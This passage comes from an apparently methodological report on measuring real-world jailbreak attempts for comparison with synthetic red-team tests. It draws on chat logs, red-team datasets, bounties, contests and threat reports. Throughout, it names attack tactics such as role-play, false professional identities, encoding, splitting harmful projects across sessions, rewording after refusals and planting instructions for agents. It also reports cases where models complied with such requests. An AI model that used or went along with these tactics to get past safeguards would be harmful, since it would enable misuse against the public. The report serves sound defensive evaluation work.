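The only off-the-shelf detector that caught most jailbreaks also flagged a huge number of harmless messages. A classifier trained on real chatbot messages worked much better. The test half contained only about 90 jailbreaks, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The table may also make the detectors look better than they are. To save work, Lin, Wang and colleagues did not hand-label many of the messages that Perspective had scored as very unlikely to be toxic, and the politest jailbreaks could be among them.

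### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary conversation?

The largest study of jailbreaks in chat logs depends heavily on toxicity scores. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, the first WildChat and two red-teaming contests. They wanted to know whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversation and, if so, whether their complexity was increasing.

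A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above a toxicity threshold of 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user did. All other conversations counted as normal. This produced 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2.1 million normal conversations. The complexity analysis used a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how well the text compresses.

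Creo and colleagues compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from the first group scores higher than a random item from the second, minus the chance that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The mean delta across 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, this is equivalent to the first item scoring higher about 50.8 percent of the time. They conclude that jailbreaks are hardly more complex than normal conversation, and suggest that human attackers have reached a limit.

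The mean makes the result look stronger than it is because positive and negative deltas cancel. For example, successful jailbreaks were longer than normal conversations (0.20) but had less varied vocabulary (−0.18). A third of the comparisons were also between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, which doesn't show whether jailbreaks differ from normal conversations. Still, 33 of the 36 deltas were below 0.15 in size, the study's cutoff for a negligible difference, so the finding doesn't depend on cancellation.

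The labels are a bigger problem. Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored intent because it is hard to measure. As a result, someone who swears at a chatbot that swears back has carried out a "successful jailbreak", and so has someone who asks for an explicit story and gets one without any trick. Someone who poses as a professional and politely obtains dangerous instructions has had a normal conversation. Mixing the groups in this way makes them look alike even if real jailbreaks are quite different. If a is the share of real jailbreaks in the "jailbreak" group, b is their share in the "normal" group, and the mislabelled cases are typical of their true kind, then

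observed delta = (a − b) × true delta.

ToxicChat provides rough estimates of a and b, since its figures imply that about 19 percent of the messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier were jailbreaks, as were about 1.6 percent of the rest. With those values, the observed delta would be about 0.17 times the true one. A true delta of 0.5, which is a large difference, would show up as less than 0.09 and count as negligible. Creo and colleagues used a different classifier for most of their data, so the right multiplier could be higher or lower, but a study with these labels could easily miss a real difference.

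Their conclusion may still be right. Shen and colleagues, who relied on users' own tags, found that jailbreak prompts were about 1.5 times as long as regular ones but close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts. But simple text doesn't prove that an attack was simple, because an expert might need weeks to find a short prompt that works. Someone assembling a reference set would be safer assuming that neither toxicity nor complexity identifies attacks well.

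### Developers' private logs

A developer's own logs avoid some of these problems. They cover ordinary users of the actual product with its safeguards in place, not just people who volunteered for research. Because each conversation is tied to an account, the developer can often link a refused request to a rephrased version sent an hour later, and can see when the person gave up. It can also see patterns across accounts.

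Publishing the logs would let outsiders check the comparison, but it would expose users. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million donated ChatGPT messages. After they removed messages in which users stated their own demographics, a language model could still work out traits such as age bracket and country for some users, though it mislabelled others.

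Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study its chat logs without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model removes any description that still contains private information. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 percent in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

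Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was generating spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed. Analysts can also use it to find attempts that existing classifiers miss, by looking for groups of conversations that seem harmful but have low classifier scores. But Clio removes small groups to protect privacy, so it may miss a new tactic that only three people use. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers and API users from their published results, and an attacker with a script might well use the API.

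Undetected attempts are a problem for private logs too. The logs contain them, but nobody has labelled them as attacks, so they are left out of the reference set. Suppose that half of real attempts use encoding and half use professional pretexts, and that the developer's classifiers catch 80 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second. A reference set built from detected attempts would be 89 percent encoding. A synthetic suite consisting mostly of encoding would then match the reference set well, even though half of real attempts use professional pretexts.

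Two detectors that work differently can give a rough estimate of how much both miss. If their misses are independent and their flags are correct, the true total is about the first one's count times the second's, divided by the number both caught. In WildChat, one classifier flagged 8.12 percent of user messages as toxic, the other flagged 6.05 percent, and both flagged 3.73 percent. The formula gives a total of about 13.2 percent, compared with the 10.46 percent that at least one classifier flagged. Even on the favourable assumption that their misses are independent, then, the two together missed about a fifth of the toxic messages. Detectors that tend to miss the same messages, as toxicity classifiers do with polite attacks, miss more than the formula suggests.

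A more direct check is to sample the conversations that no detector flagged. In *sharetrawl*, a stronger model reviewed 2,000 conversations that a cheaper model had rejected, and flagged one. That suggests about 76 missed cases among the 151,783 rejected conversations, and at most 429. The same miss rate in a log of 100 million unflagged conversations would mean around 50,000 missed cases, enough to change the mix of tactics completely. The check also assumes that the stronger model can recognise a polite attack, so a developer should also have people who know the domain read some of the sample.

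Company chat logs don't include misuse attempts by people who run open-weight models on their own computers, so no method of sampling the logs will find those attempts.

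## Collecting attempts from bug bounties, human red teams and threat reports

Researchers have to work out which conversations in a chat log are attacks. That's much easier when a company hires the attackers, offers them a prize or catches them breaking its rules. But somebody then decides what the attackers should aim for, what counts as a win, or which cases to publish, and those decisions affect the mix of tactics.

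### Paid red teams

Li, Han and colleagues released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, with their 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The attackers were experienced red-teamers at the data company Scale AI. Most had done pre-release testing on at least three leading language models, and all were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees.

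Most of the work used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The red-teamers tried to get Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to answer them while one of four defences protected it. Up to three people attempted each request against each defence, with a limit of 30 minutes per person. They saw only a chat window, but they could send as many messages as they liked and choose how random the replies were. An attack counted as a success if the attacker and a human reviewer both judged it a success and GPT-4o classified it as one.

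The dataset contains tactics that worked for skilled people, but no evidence about what attackers want, because Li and colleagues assigned the goals. It leaves out every failed attempt, and the team removed many requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before publishing it.

The tactics that worked depended heavily on the defence. The red-teamers labelled each success with one main tactic, and the last column below gives the share they labelled as direct requests, in which the red-teamer mainly just asked.

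| Defence | Requests that people unlocked | Requests that at least one of six automated attacks unlocked | Direct requests as a share of people's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 32% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 14% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 53% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | Not run | 30% |

The requests were the same each time, so the differences in the last column come from the defences and possibly from the red-teamers, who varied by defence. A developer who copied this mix of tactics into its own test would partly be testing for the weaknesses of four defences from 2024.

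### What happens when only successes are kept

A red-teaming challenge in Italy also recorded failed attempts. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The students produced 1,364 adversarial conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The conversations were mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages in each.

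Impersonation or fiction appeared in 51.0 percent of the conversations but accounted for only about 30 percent of the 2,296 labels across all seven families of tactics, because most conversations had several labels. The tasks may have affected the mix of tactics. Three of the nine were to get around arbitrary restrictions, reveal a hidden word and extract the model's hidden instructions. These are common exercises in security contests but unlikely goals for a fraudster.

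Since Giarrusso and colleagues kept the failures, their figures show what discarding them would do. Impersonation and fiction would rise from 51.0 to 56.8 percent of conversations. Encoding and other disguises of the text would fall from 10.2 to 7.0 percent, and conversations with no recognisable technique from 8.1 to 3.8 percent. In general,

share of successes = share of attempts × the tactic's success rate ÷ overall success rate.

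The distortion can be much larger when tactics' success rates differ more. In the invented example from the opening section, professional pretexts make up 25 percent of real attempts but 40 percent of successes, while plain requests make up 15 percent of attempts but under 5 percent of successes. A developer who mistook the mix of successes for the mix of attempts would forecast a success rate of 8.6 percent instead of the real 6.25 percent.

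### Comparing people with programs

Li and colleagues' red-teamers beat the automated attacks on all three defences tested with both, even when a success by any of six programs counted for the automated side. But the programs could send only one message, and about 92 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one. The experiment can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of a longer conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several messages, because its code wasn't available yet. They warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

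Defences may rank differently against automated attacks and human attackers. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke it more often. This is only one rough example, because the automated results for Cygnet came from its developers' own tests, but a reversal like this would mislead a developer who relied on automated results to choose between two defences.

A year later, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported what looks like the opposite result. The study covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free platform where people try to beat protected language models, typically by getting them to reveal a secret string. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand. Automated attacks did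 better than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on many of them only a handful of people had used automation.

People chose for themselves whether to automate, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled or more determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Mulla and colleagues added to this difference by initially labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, which put people who gave up quickly in the manual group.

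Automation also meant different things in the two studies. Li and colleagues ran published attack programs with their default settings. On Crucible, 187 of the 347 automated efforts also included manual sessions, so "automated" often meant that a person worked out an idea and then used a script to try variations. Both findings can be right, because people may beat a program that runs without human guidance and do better still when they use one themselves.

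Other results since 2024 favour automation, including GPT-Red's lead over human red-teamers on prompt injection. In the Italian challenge, students could paste in trigger phrases that optimisation programs had found in earlier research. These worked in 12 of 51 conversations, a higher rate than for any of the seven families of tactics, though 12 successes is a small number. The 2024 finding doesn't establish that people generally attack better than programs. These success rates also don't show whether the programs use the same tactics as people.

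Crucible's logs include failures, which makes them a better record of attempts than a list of successes. But the attempts are spread very unevenly across users and challenges. One user made nearly 18 percent of all attempts, while the median user made 18 attempts. A single challenge drew about 26 percent of the total. As with chat logs, a developer using this data would need to cap how much any one user or challenge contributes.

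### Bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find a weakness and report it to the company. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with multiple jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and again reserved the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the company turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Applicants submit their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

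If a bounty pays only for the first success, the developer may hear about each weakness just once. Suppose 30 participants find the same role-play attack and one submits it first. The other 29 have little reason to report it, and people who tried something else and failed have even less reason to report their attempts. The collection might then contain one role-play attack and one cipher attack, even though 30 people used role-play and only one used a cipher.

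The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rules also required a single prompt to work in a clean chat without triggering moderation, so participants competing for the top prize had no reason to build up a request over several days or spread it across accounts, as some real offenders do. A real attacker might need only one answer, but a participant who gets four out of five receives a smaller award only if OpenAI chooses to give one.

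A bug bounty is nearly useless for estimating how often real attackers use each tactic. It is much better for testing the claim that no attacker can succeed with a given amount of effort, because one valid submission disproves it. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret. It is strong evidence for the safeguards if 500 specialists spent a month trying to win it, but not if ten people each spent an evening. Developers who cite an unclaimed prize should publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what they tried.

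Bounties can pay for more than successful attacks. OpenAI's separate bounty for vulnerabilities in its software pays more for high-quality reports (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A jailbreak programme could pay a small amount for complete logs, including failed attempts. This would give a better record of what participants tried, but they would still be vetted researchers seeking a prize. OpenAI's software bounty also gives larger bonuses to participants at higher loyalty tiers. That is sensible for finding bugs, but in a jailbreak programme it could concentrate the data among a few regular participants.

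### Prize contests

Contests attract more varied attackers than a private bounty, but the sponsors choose the goals. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for attacks on AI agents. Contestants had to hide instructions in material an agent would come across while working, such as a web page. When the Arena opened in 2024, most AI applications were chatbots. A researcher comparing the two years would see a large change in tactics, much of it due to a change in what the sponsors wanted to test.

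The participants have changed too. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the attacks now take much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are able and willing to do them. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Outside researchers may therefore never see some of the most skilled attempts.

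Contest data is still useful for comparing models, as long as the same people attack each one under the same rules. It can also give success rates for separate tactics if the organisers keep records of failed attempts. But it can't show what share of real attackers would choose each tactic when nobody has assigned them a goal.

### What caught offenders did

Threat reports describe people a company has caught misusing its models, so the attackers chose the goals themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, propaganda and weapons work.

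Offenders repeatedly split tasks into innocent-looking parts. One Iranian offender built surveillance malware by dividing the project into what looked like ordinary web-development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work arrived in pieces across later, smaller sessions. In four weapons-development cases, the offenders also spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. An automated adversary that works within one conversation can't reproduce this tactic. A reference set that treats every conversation separately will also miss it, because each piece looks harmless.

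Some offenders claimed to be legitimate professionals. One, whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer, posed as an equipment maker in the US defence sector while working on an anti-torpedo system. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a seller on a Russian-language forum recommended posing as a legitimate auditor and switching to other companies' models if Claude kept refusing.

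Offenders' reactions to refusals are especially useful, because contests and bounties rarely capture them. Someone building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording when Claude refused, then continued the project. The operators of a platform for life scientists, which evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, used a more permissive competitor for biology requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used some of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. A test of one model would record the last two cases as failed attacks, even though the work continued on other models.

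### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Much of the misuse in these reports involved requests that a model would have little reason to refuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. Anthropic banned someone who ordered political posts in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary Kenyans. That person also used the same template to advertise shops. Another user was buying restricted goods for Russian customers, and Anthropic notes that each request for a price quote or supplier looked mundane.

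A synthetic set of only jailbreaks leaves out this kind of misuse. Adding plain requests helps only if the judge can recognise when the misuse has succeeded. A reply that formats a list of usernames contains nothing prohibited, so a judge given only that reply will count the exchange as harmless. The developer has to decide whether its safety claim covers such cases. If it does, the test needs whole projects with a harmful purpose and a judge that can assess several conversations together. Measures such as account monitoring also matter more against such misuse than refusal training.

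Threat reports provide better evidence about goals and products than about jailbreak tactics. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. About 67 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

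In the catalogue, "obfuscation", which 64.7 percent of the accounts used, means disguising malicious files from security software, not disguising requests to Claude. The percentages can help a developer choose which cyber tasks to include in a test, but not how many synthetic attackers should use ciphers or role-play. The study also found that 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that can write and run programs, so tests in an ordinary chat window would miss the setting in which most of these offenders worked.

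### How cases get into a report

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". It picked the most notable and novel ones. The report includes nine influence operations and six cases involving conventional weapons, but that doesn't mean propaganda is only one and a half times as common as weapons work. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily.

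A case has to be detected before anyone can choose to publish it. Anthropic writes that openly malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated offender, since skilled ones can make dangerous work look legitimate. If so, the offenders it catches will tend to be less careful than the ones it misses. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise, so a developer shouldn't treat all of it as a change in attackers' behaviour.

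Cases that start with an outside tip are useful for testing a company's detectors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. For each case, a developer can check whether its classifiers had already flagged the account. If they usually hadn't, the reference set is probably missing many similar attempts.

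Even one company's complete records would show only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

A developer can use threat reports as a checklist to make sure its synthetic attacks include split tasks, false identities and rewording after a refusal. The reports can't show how much of the test each tactic should make up. The table compares threat reports with the other sources for the three kinds of safety claim described earlier.

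| Source | Forecast of how often misuse succeeds | Claim that one model is safer than another | Claim that no attacker with a given effort can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted jailbreak prompts | Weak: few failures and often no goals | Useful as a fixed set of known attacks | Can disprove it; show what novices can copy |
| Public chat logs | Some use for everyday misuse, but the users are volunteers | Useful for realistic goals and wording | Weak: probably few skilled attackers |
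| Developer's own logs | Best available, for attempts that it can recognise | Limited to its own models | Help set realistic limits on time and retries |
| Paid red teams | Weak: assigned goals and unusual skill | Good if the same testers attack each model | Good if the developer records their effort |
| Open challenges and contests | Give success rates by tactic if failures are kept, but not real tactic shares | Good if the rules and participants match | Useful if skilled people take part |
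| Bounties | Almost none | Weak, because turnout and rules differ | One success disproves it; an unclaimed prize counts only if turnout is known |
| Threat reports | Suggest goals and tactics to include, but give no success rates | Almost none | Show what skills and resources real attackers have |

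## Labelling tactics so that two sets can be compared

Chat logs, contest transcripts and attack programs' output record attacks in different ways. Before comparing real attempts with synthetic ones, a developer has to convert them all to the same kind of record, with one field for the goal and another for the tactics. Seemingly minor decisions, such as whether to count messages or conversations, can change a tactic's share severalfold.

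### Messages, conversations and accounts

Suppose nine people each send a single role-play message, and a tenth escalates gradually over eleven messages. Gradual escalation accounts for 10 percent of the conversations but 55 percent of the messages. The developer can use either figure, as long as it counts both sets the same way.

Labelling each message separately preserves the order in which tactics were used. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains a program to write varied multi-turn attacks, a language model reads the whole conversation and then labels each message, leaving the label blank if the message only builds rapport. But gradual escalation happens across messages and may not be visible in any single one, so the conversation as a whole needs labels too.

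Developers can spot offenders who split a task across sessions only by linking conversations from the same account. Public data rarely allows this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chatbot use over time, links WildChat conversations by a scrambled version of the user's IP address, and its researchers treat their user-level results with caution. People in an office who share one address could look like one heavy user.

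For most safety claims the best unit is the attempt, meaning a conversation plus any linked ones, because the success rate counts attempts. A developer can label each message and then record every tactic that appears in any of them as part of the attempt. But longer attempts collect more labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly sees a professional pretext in 1 percent of messages, and the mistakes are independent, about 18 percent of 20-message attempts will be wrongly recorded as using one. Synthetic attackers that talk for longer than people do would seem to use more tactics for this reason alone.

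### Goals, tactics and combinations

Some labels combine a goal with a tactic. For example, one published list of tactics includes role-play as a sexual character. If sexual content is a more frequent goal in the real set than in the synthetic set, that label will be more common in the real set even if role-play is equally common in both. Recording "sexual content" and "role-play" in separate fields avoids this problem.

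Maple and colleagues give each attack in the MLCommons benchmark a single label, for its dominant mechanism. That works for a team that builds its own attacks, but real attempts often combine tactics. In the Italian student challenge, Giarrusso and colleagues found 240 conversations that combined a harmless-sounding context with other techniques, and only 51 that used it alone. The most effective pair of techniques worked in 6 of 20 conversations, and a single label would have left out one of the two. With several labels per attempt, the shares add up to more than 100 percent, so a forecast like the one in the opening section needs a row for each common combination. Labellers also need a "no tactic" label for plain requests, or they will feel obliged to assign a tactic.

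Labellers shouldn't know which set a record came from. Someone who expects programs to use elaborate tricks may see a pretext in a synthetic message but only background in an identical real one. The developer should shuffle the two sets together and remove timestamps, model names and other giveaways. Tidying the text is riskier because it could remove tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, count both typing in capitals to sound authoritative and deliberate misspellings as tactics. Labellers may still recognise a program's style, and asking them to guess the source of each record would show how well the blinding worked.

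### Fixed lists and lists drawn from the data

The MLCommons list has 17 mechanisms in eight categories, with written rules for placing each attack. Giarrusso and colleagues assembled their list of seven families from earlier research and refined it as they read the students' attacks. With a fixed list, a developer can sort both sets into the same categories and repeat the comparison a year later. But the list will miss any tactic that nobody thought to include. The MLCommons list, for example, was made for single messages and has no label for gradual escalation.

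Drawing the list of tactics from the data can reveal unfamiliar tactics, but if a developer uses only synthetic attacks, labellers will have to force real tactics missing from the list into the nearest category, and the two sets will look more alike than they are. A reasonable compromise is to draw the list from both sets, freeze it, relabel everything from scratch and keep an "other" category. If that category starts to grow, the list is out of date.

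### How WildTeaming mined real chats

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) is an early and very large example of drawing a list of tactics from data. The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started with single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. They sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply. They then read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics.

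GPT-4 did the rest of the labelling. For each prompt, it first restated the underlying request in plain words to separate the goal from the tactics. It then listed every tactic it could find, including new ones, with a quotation and a reason for each. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics. Many described the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped them into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions.

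That number depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as the same, and it surely exceeds the number of distinct ideas. One cluster contains ways of setting up a fictional scenario, and another contains ways of role-playing a rule-breaker, including inventing an imaginary AI without ethical guidelines. Many people would combine these two. A third cluster includes directly telling the model to produce harmful content, which is a plain request.

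The researchers also ran GPT-4 on prompts from PAIR, TAP and PAP, and on posted jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection. In PAIR and TAP, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAP rewords requests using persuasion techniques.

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Posted jailbreaks | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
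| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 |

Real users' prompts contained more tactics each than the programs' did. Their cluster counts can't be compared fairly, because the sample of real chats was 42 times as large as PAIR's. The 666 posted jailbreaks allow a fairer comparison. Each extra prompt tends to add fewer new clusters, so a random 400 of the 666 should contain at least 400/666 of the clusters, or about 306, which is nearly twice PAIR's 162. But another collection of known jailbreaks, a benchmark's 1,400 templated prompts, had only 280 clusters and 3.24 tactics per prompt.

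The figure of 6.26 also partly reflects GPT-4's instructions to be exhaustive. The *CoFiBreak* labeller, which was told that most messages use at most two tactics, would presumably have found fewer. The 16,854 prompts aren't a representative sample of real attempts, because the researchers filtered out jailbreaks that failed on the weak model and used only single-turn conversations, which ruled out gradual escalation.

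### Why recombined tactics don't match real use

The WildTeaming researchers then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using randomly chosen tactics from the collection. This method got GPT-4 to give a harmful answer to 79.9 percent of 159 test requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6 percent. It was much better than PAIR at finding several different attacks on the same request. With 30 tries per request, its success rate was 60.1 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for PAIR, averaged over the goals of finding one to five distinct attacks.

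These attacks use real users' tactics, but not in realistic proportions. In the main experiments, every attack had four assigned tactics. One was always supplying the opening of the model's answer, because PAIR relies on it, so its share was 100 percent regardless of how often real users used it. The program picked the other three at random. The rewriting model also had instructions to use as many of the assigned tactics as possible, which makes plain requests and single-tactic attempts unlikely.

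Picking tactics at random would not reproduce the real combinations, even if it kept each tactic's overall frequency. Suppose 40 percent of real attempts use role-play, 25 percent use a professional pretext, and none use both. A program that picked each tactic independently at those rates would use both in 10 percent of its attacks. Real combinations are uneven, and WildTeaming found that less common tactics often appeared alongside a few dominant ones, such as fictional justifications.

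*The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) applied 912 sets of tactics from WildTeaming's published dataset to the same 125 harmful requests. Because every set is paired once with every request, the resulting 114,000 prompts don't show which tactics are popular or what people use them for.

Recombination is still a good way to find weaknesses and train defences. When the WildTeaming dataset was added to a small model's training, the success rate of posted jailbreaks fell from 66.0 to 14.0 percent. WildTeaming acknowledges that its synthetic prompts don't fully resemble real ones.

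### Checking the labeller

If two people can't agree on which attempts use a tactic, its share doesn't mean much. The simplest check is to have them label the same sample independently, but the percentage of matching labels is misleading for rare tactics. Two people who each mark 5 percent of attempts at random will agree 90.5 percent of the time, nearly always because both left the attempt unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

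κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as in this example.

Other statistics handle chance agreement differently and can give very different values for the same ratings. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in English and Spanish, annotators' ratings matched 65.7 percent of the time. Their agreement was 0.533 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.874 by Gwet's AC2. For US English alone, alpha was 0.785. A developer should therefore name the statistic and report it separately for each tactic and each set. If agreement on a tactic is poor, the tactic's definition probably needs rewriting.

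Large sets require a model as the labeller, but in one test a model did this poorly. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 91 successful attacks by hand, then asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in them. On average it named only 22 percent of the families they had found, or 26 percent when given their list. This is partly because they asked only for techniques likely to make the attacked model comply in its next reply. GPT-5 was much better at recognising that someone was attempting a jailbreak, which it did in 78.0 percent of cases with the list.

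Using several models doesn't guarantee better labels. Hossain and colleagues had six small models label the goal of each request, in this case a type of cyberattack, and took the majority vote. Voting can correct a mistake that only one or two models make, but the result will still be wrong if most of them make the same mistake, so a developer still has to check it against labels from people.

Requiring quoted evidence for each label helps a little. The *CoFiBreak* labeller has to support each tactic with an exact quotation of at least 15 characters, and a program discards the label if the quotation isn't in the message. This removed 0.7 to 1.7 percent of labels. The check catches invented quotations, but not misread evidence or missed tactics.

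Anyone who tunes a labeller on some hand-labelled records and tests it on others should keep all messages from a conversation in the same set. Otherwise the labeller could score well by recognising conversations it was tuned on. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) draws its 2,302 labelled messages from only 158 conversations and sets aside 11 whole conversations for testing.

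The most important check when comparing the two sets is to measure the labeller's errors separately on real and synthetic text. Sensitivity is the share of attempts with a tactic that the labeller correctly marks, and specificity is the share of attempts without it that the labeller correctly leaves unmarked. Either could easily differ between the sets, for instance if synthetic attempts state a pretext in the first sentence and people only hint at it.

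Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparing two models can give the wrong answer if the judge's error rates are assumed to be the same for both. The paper measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 0 means no better than guessing. When one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison, assuming equal error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It measures a labeller's errors on comparisons involving AI-written reviews, then applies them to comparisons between human reviews, and it calls this assumption plausible but untested.

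### Correcting for labelling errors

Once a developer knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate a tactic's true share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 95 percent and an observed share of 8 percent, this gives 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4 percent. If 40 of 1,000 attempts use the tactic, the labeller catches 32 of them and wrongly marks 48 of the other 960, or 5 percent. It therefore marks 80 attempts in total, which is the observed 8 percent, and most of those 80 don't use the tactic.

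The same labeller would understate a very common tactic, because it would miss more cases than it falsely flagged. The two kinds of error cancel at a true share of 20 percent. If one set has a true share of 4 percent and the other 20 percent, the developer will observe 8 and 20 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of 16, so uncorrected labels make synthetic attacks look more realistic than they are. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, explains that when the error rates are the same for both sets, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.75 here.

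Unequal error rates can completely hide a difference between the two sets. Suppose the labeller finds a tactic in 8 percent of each set. If its sensitivity is 95 percent and its specificity is 99 percent on synthetic text, the corrected share for the synthetic set is 7.4 percent. Different error rates on real text could bring the corrected share for the real set down to 4 percent.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty. If the developer estimated the error rates from 100 attempts that use the tactic and 100 that don't, the 4 percent figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, however large the full set is. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about specificity, so it helps to hand-label many more attempts that don't use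 the tactic. Hand-labelling a random sample of 2,000 attempts would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points.

But those 2,000 hand labels alone would give a margin of about 0.9 points. For a rare tactic and a labeller this unreliable, the developer would do better to ignore the model's labels or give them little weight. In simulations, Fiedler got more dependable results from PPI++, which starts with the tactic's share of the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the model's labels. PPI++ requires hand labels from both sets, which a careful developer would want anyway.

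The developer also has to measure the error rates in the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, calls its corrected figures rough because it measured the judge's misses per failure pattern but the judge's flags per message. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, so a lack of flags was almost no evidence that failures were rare.

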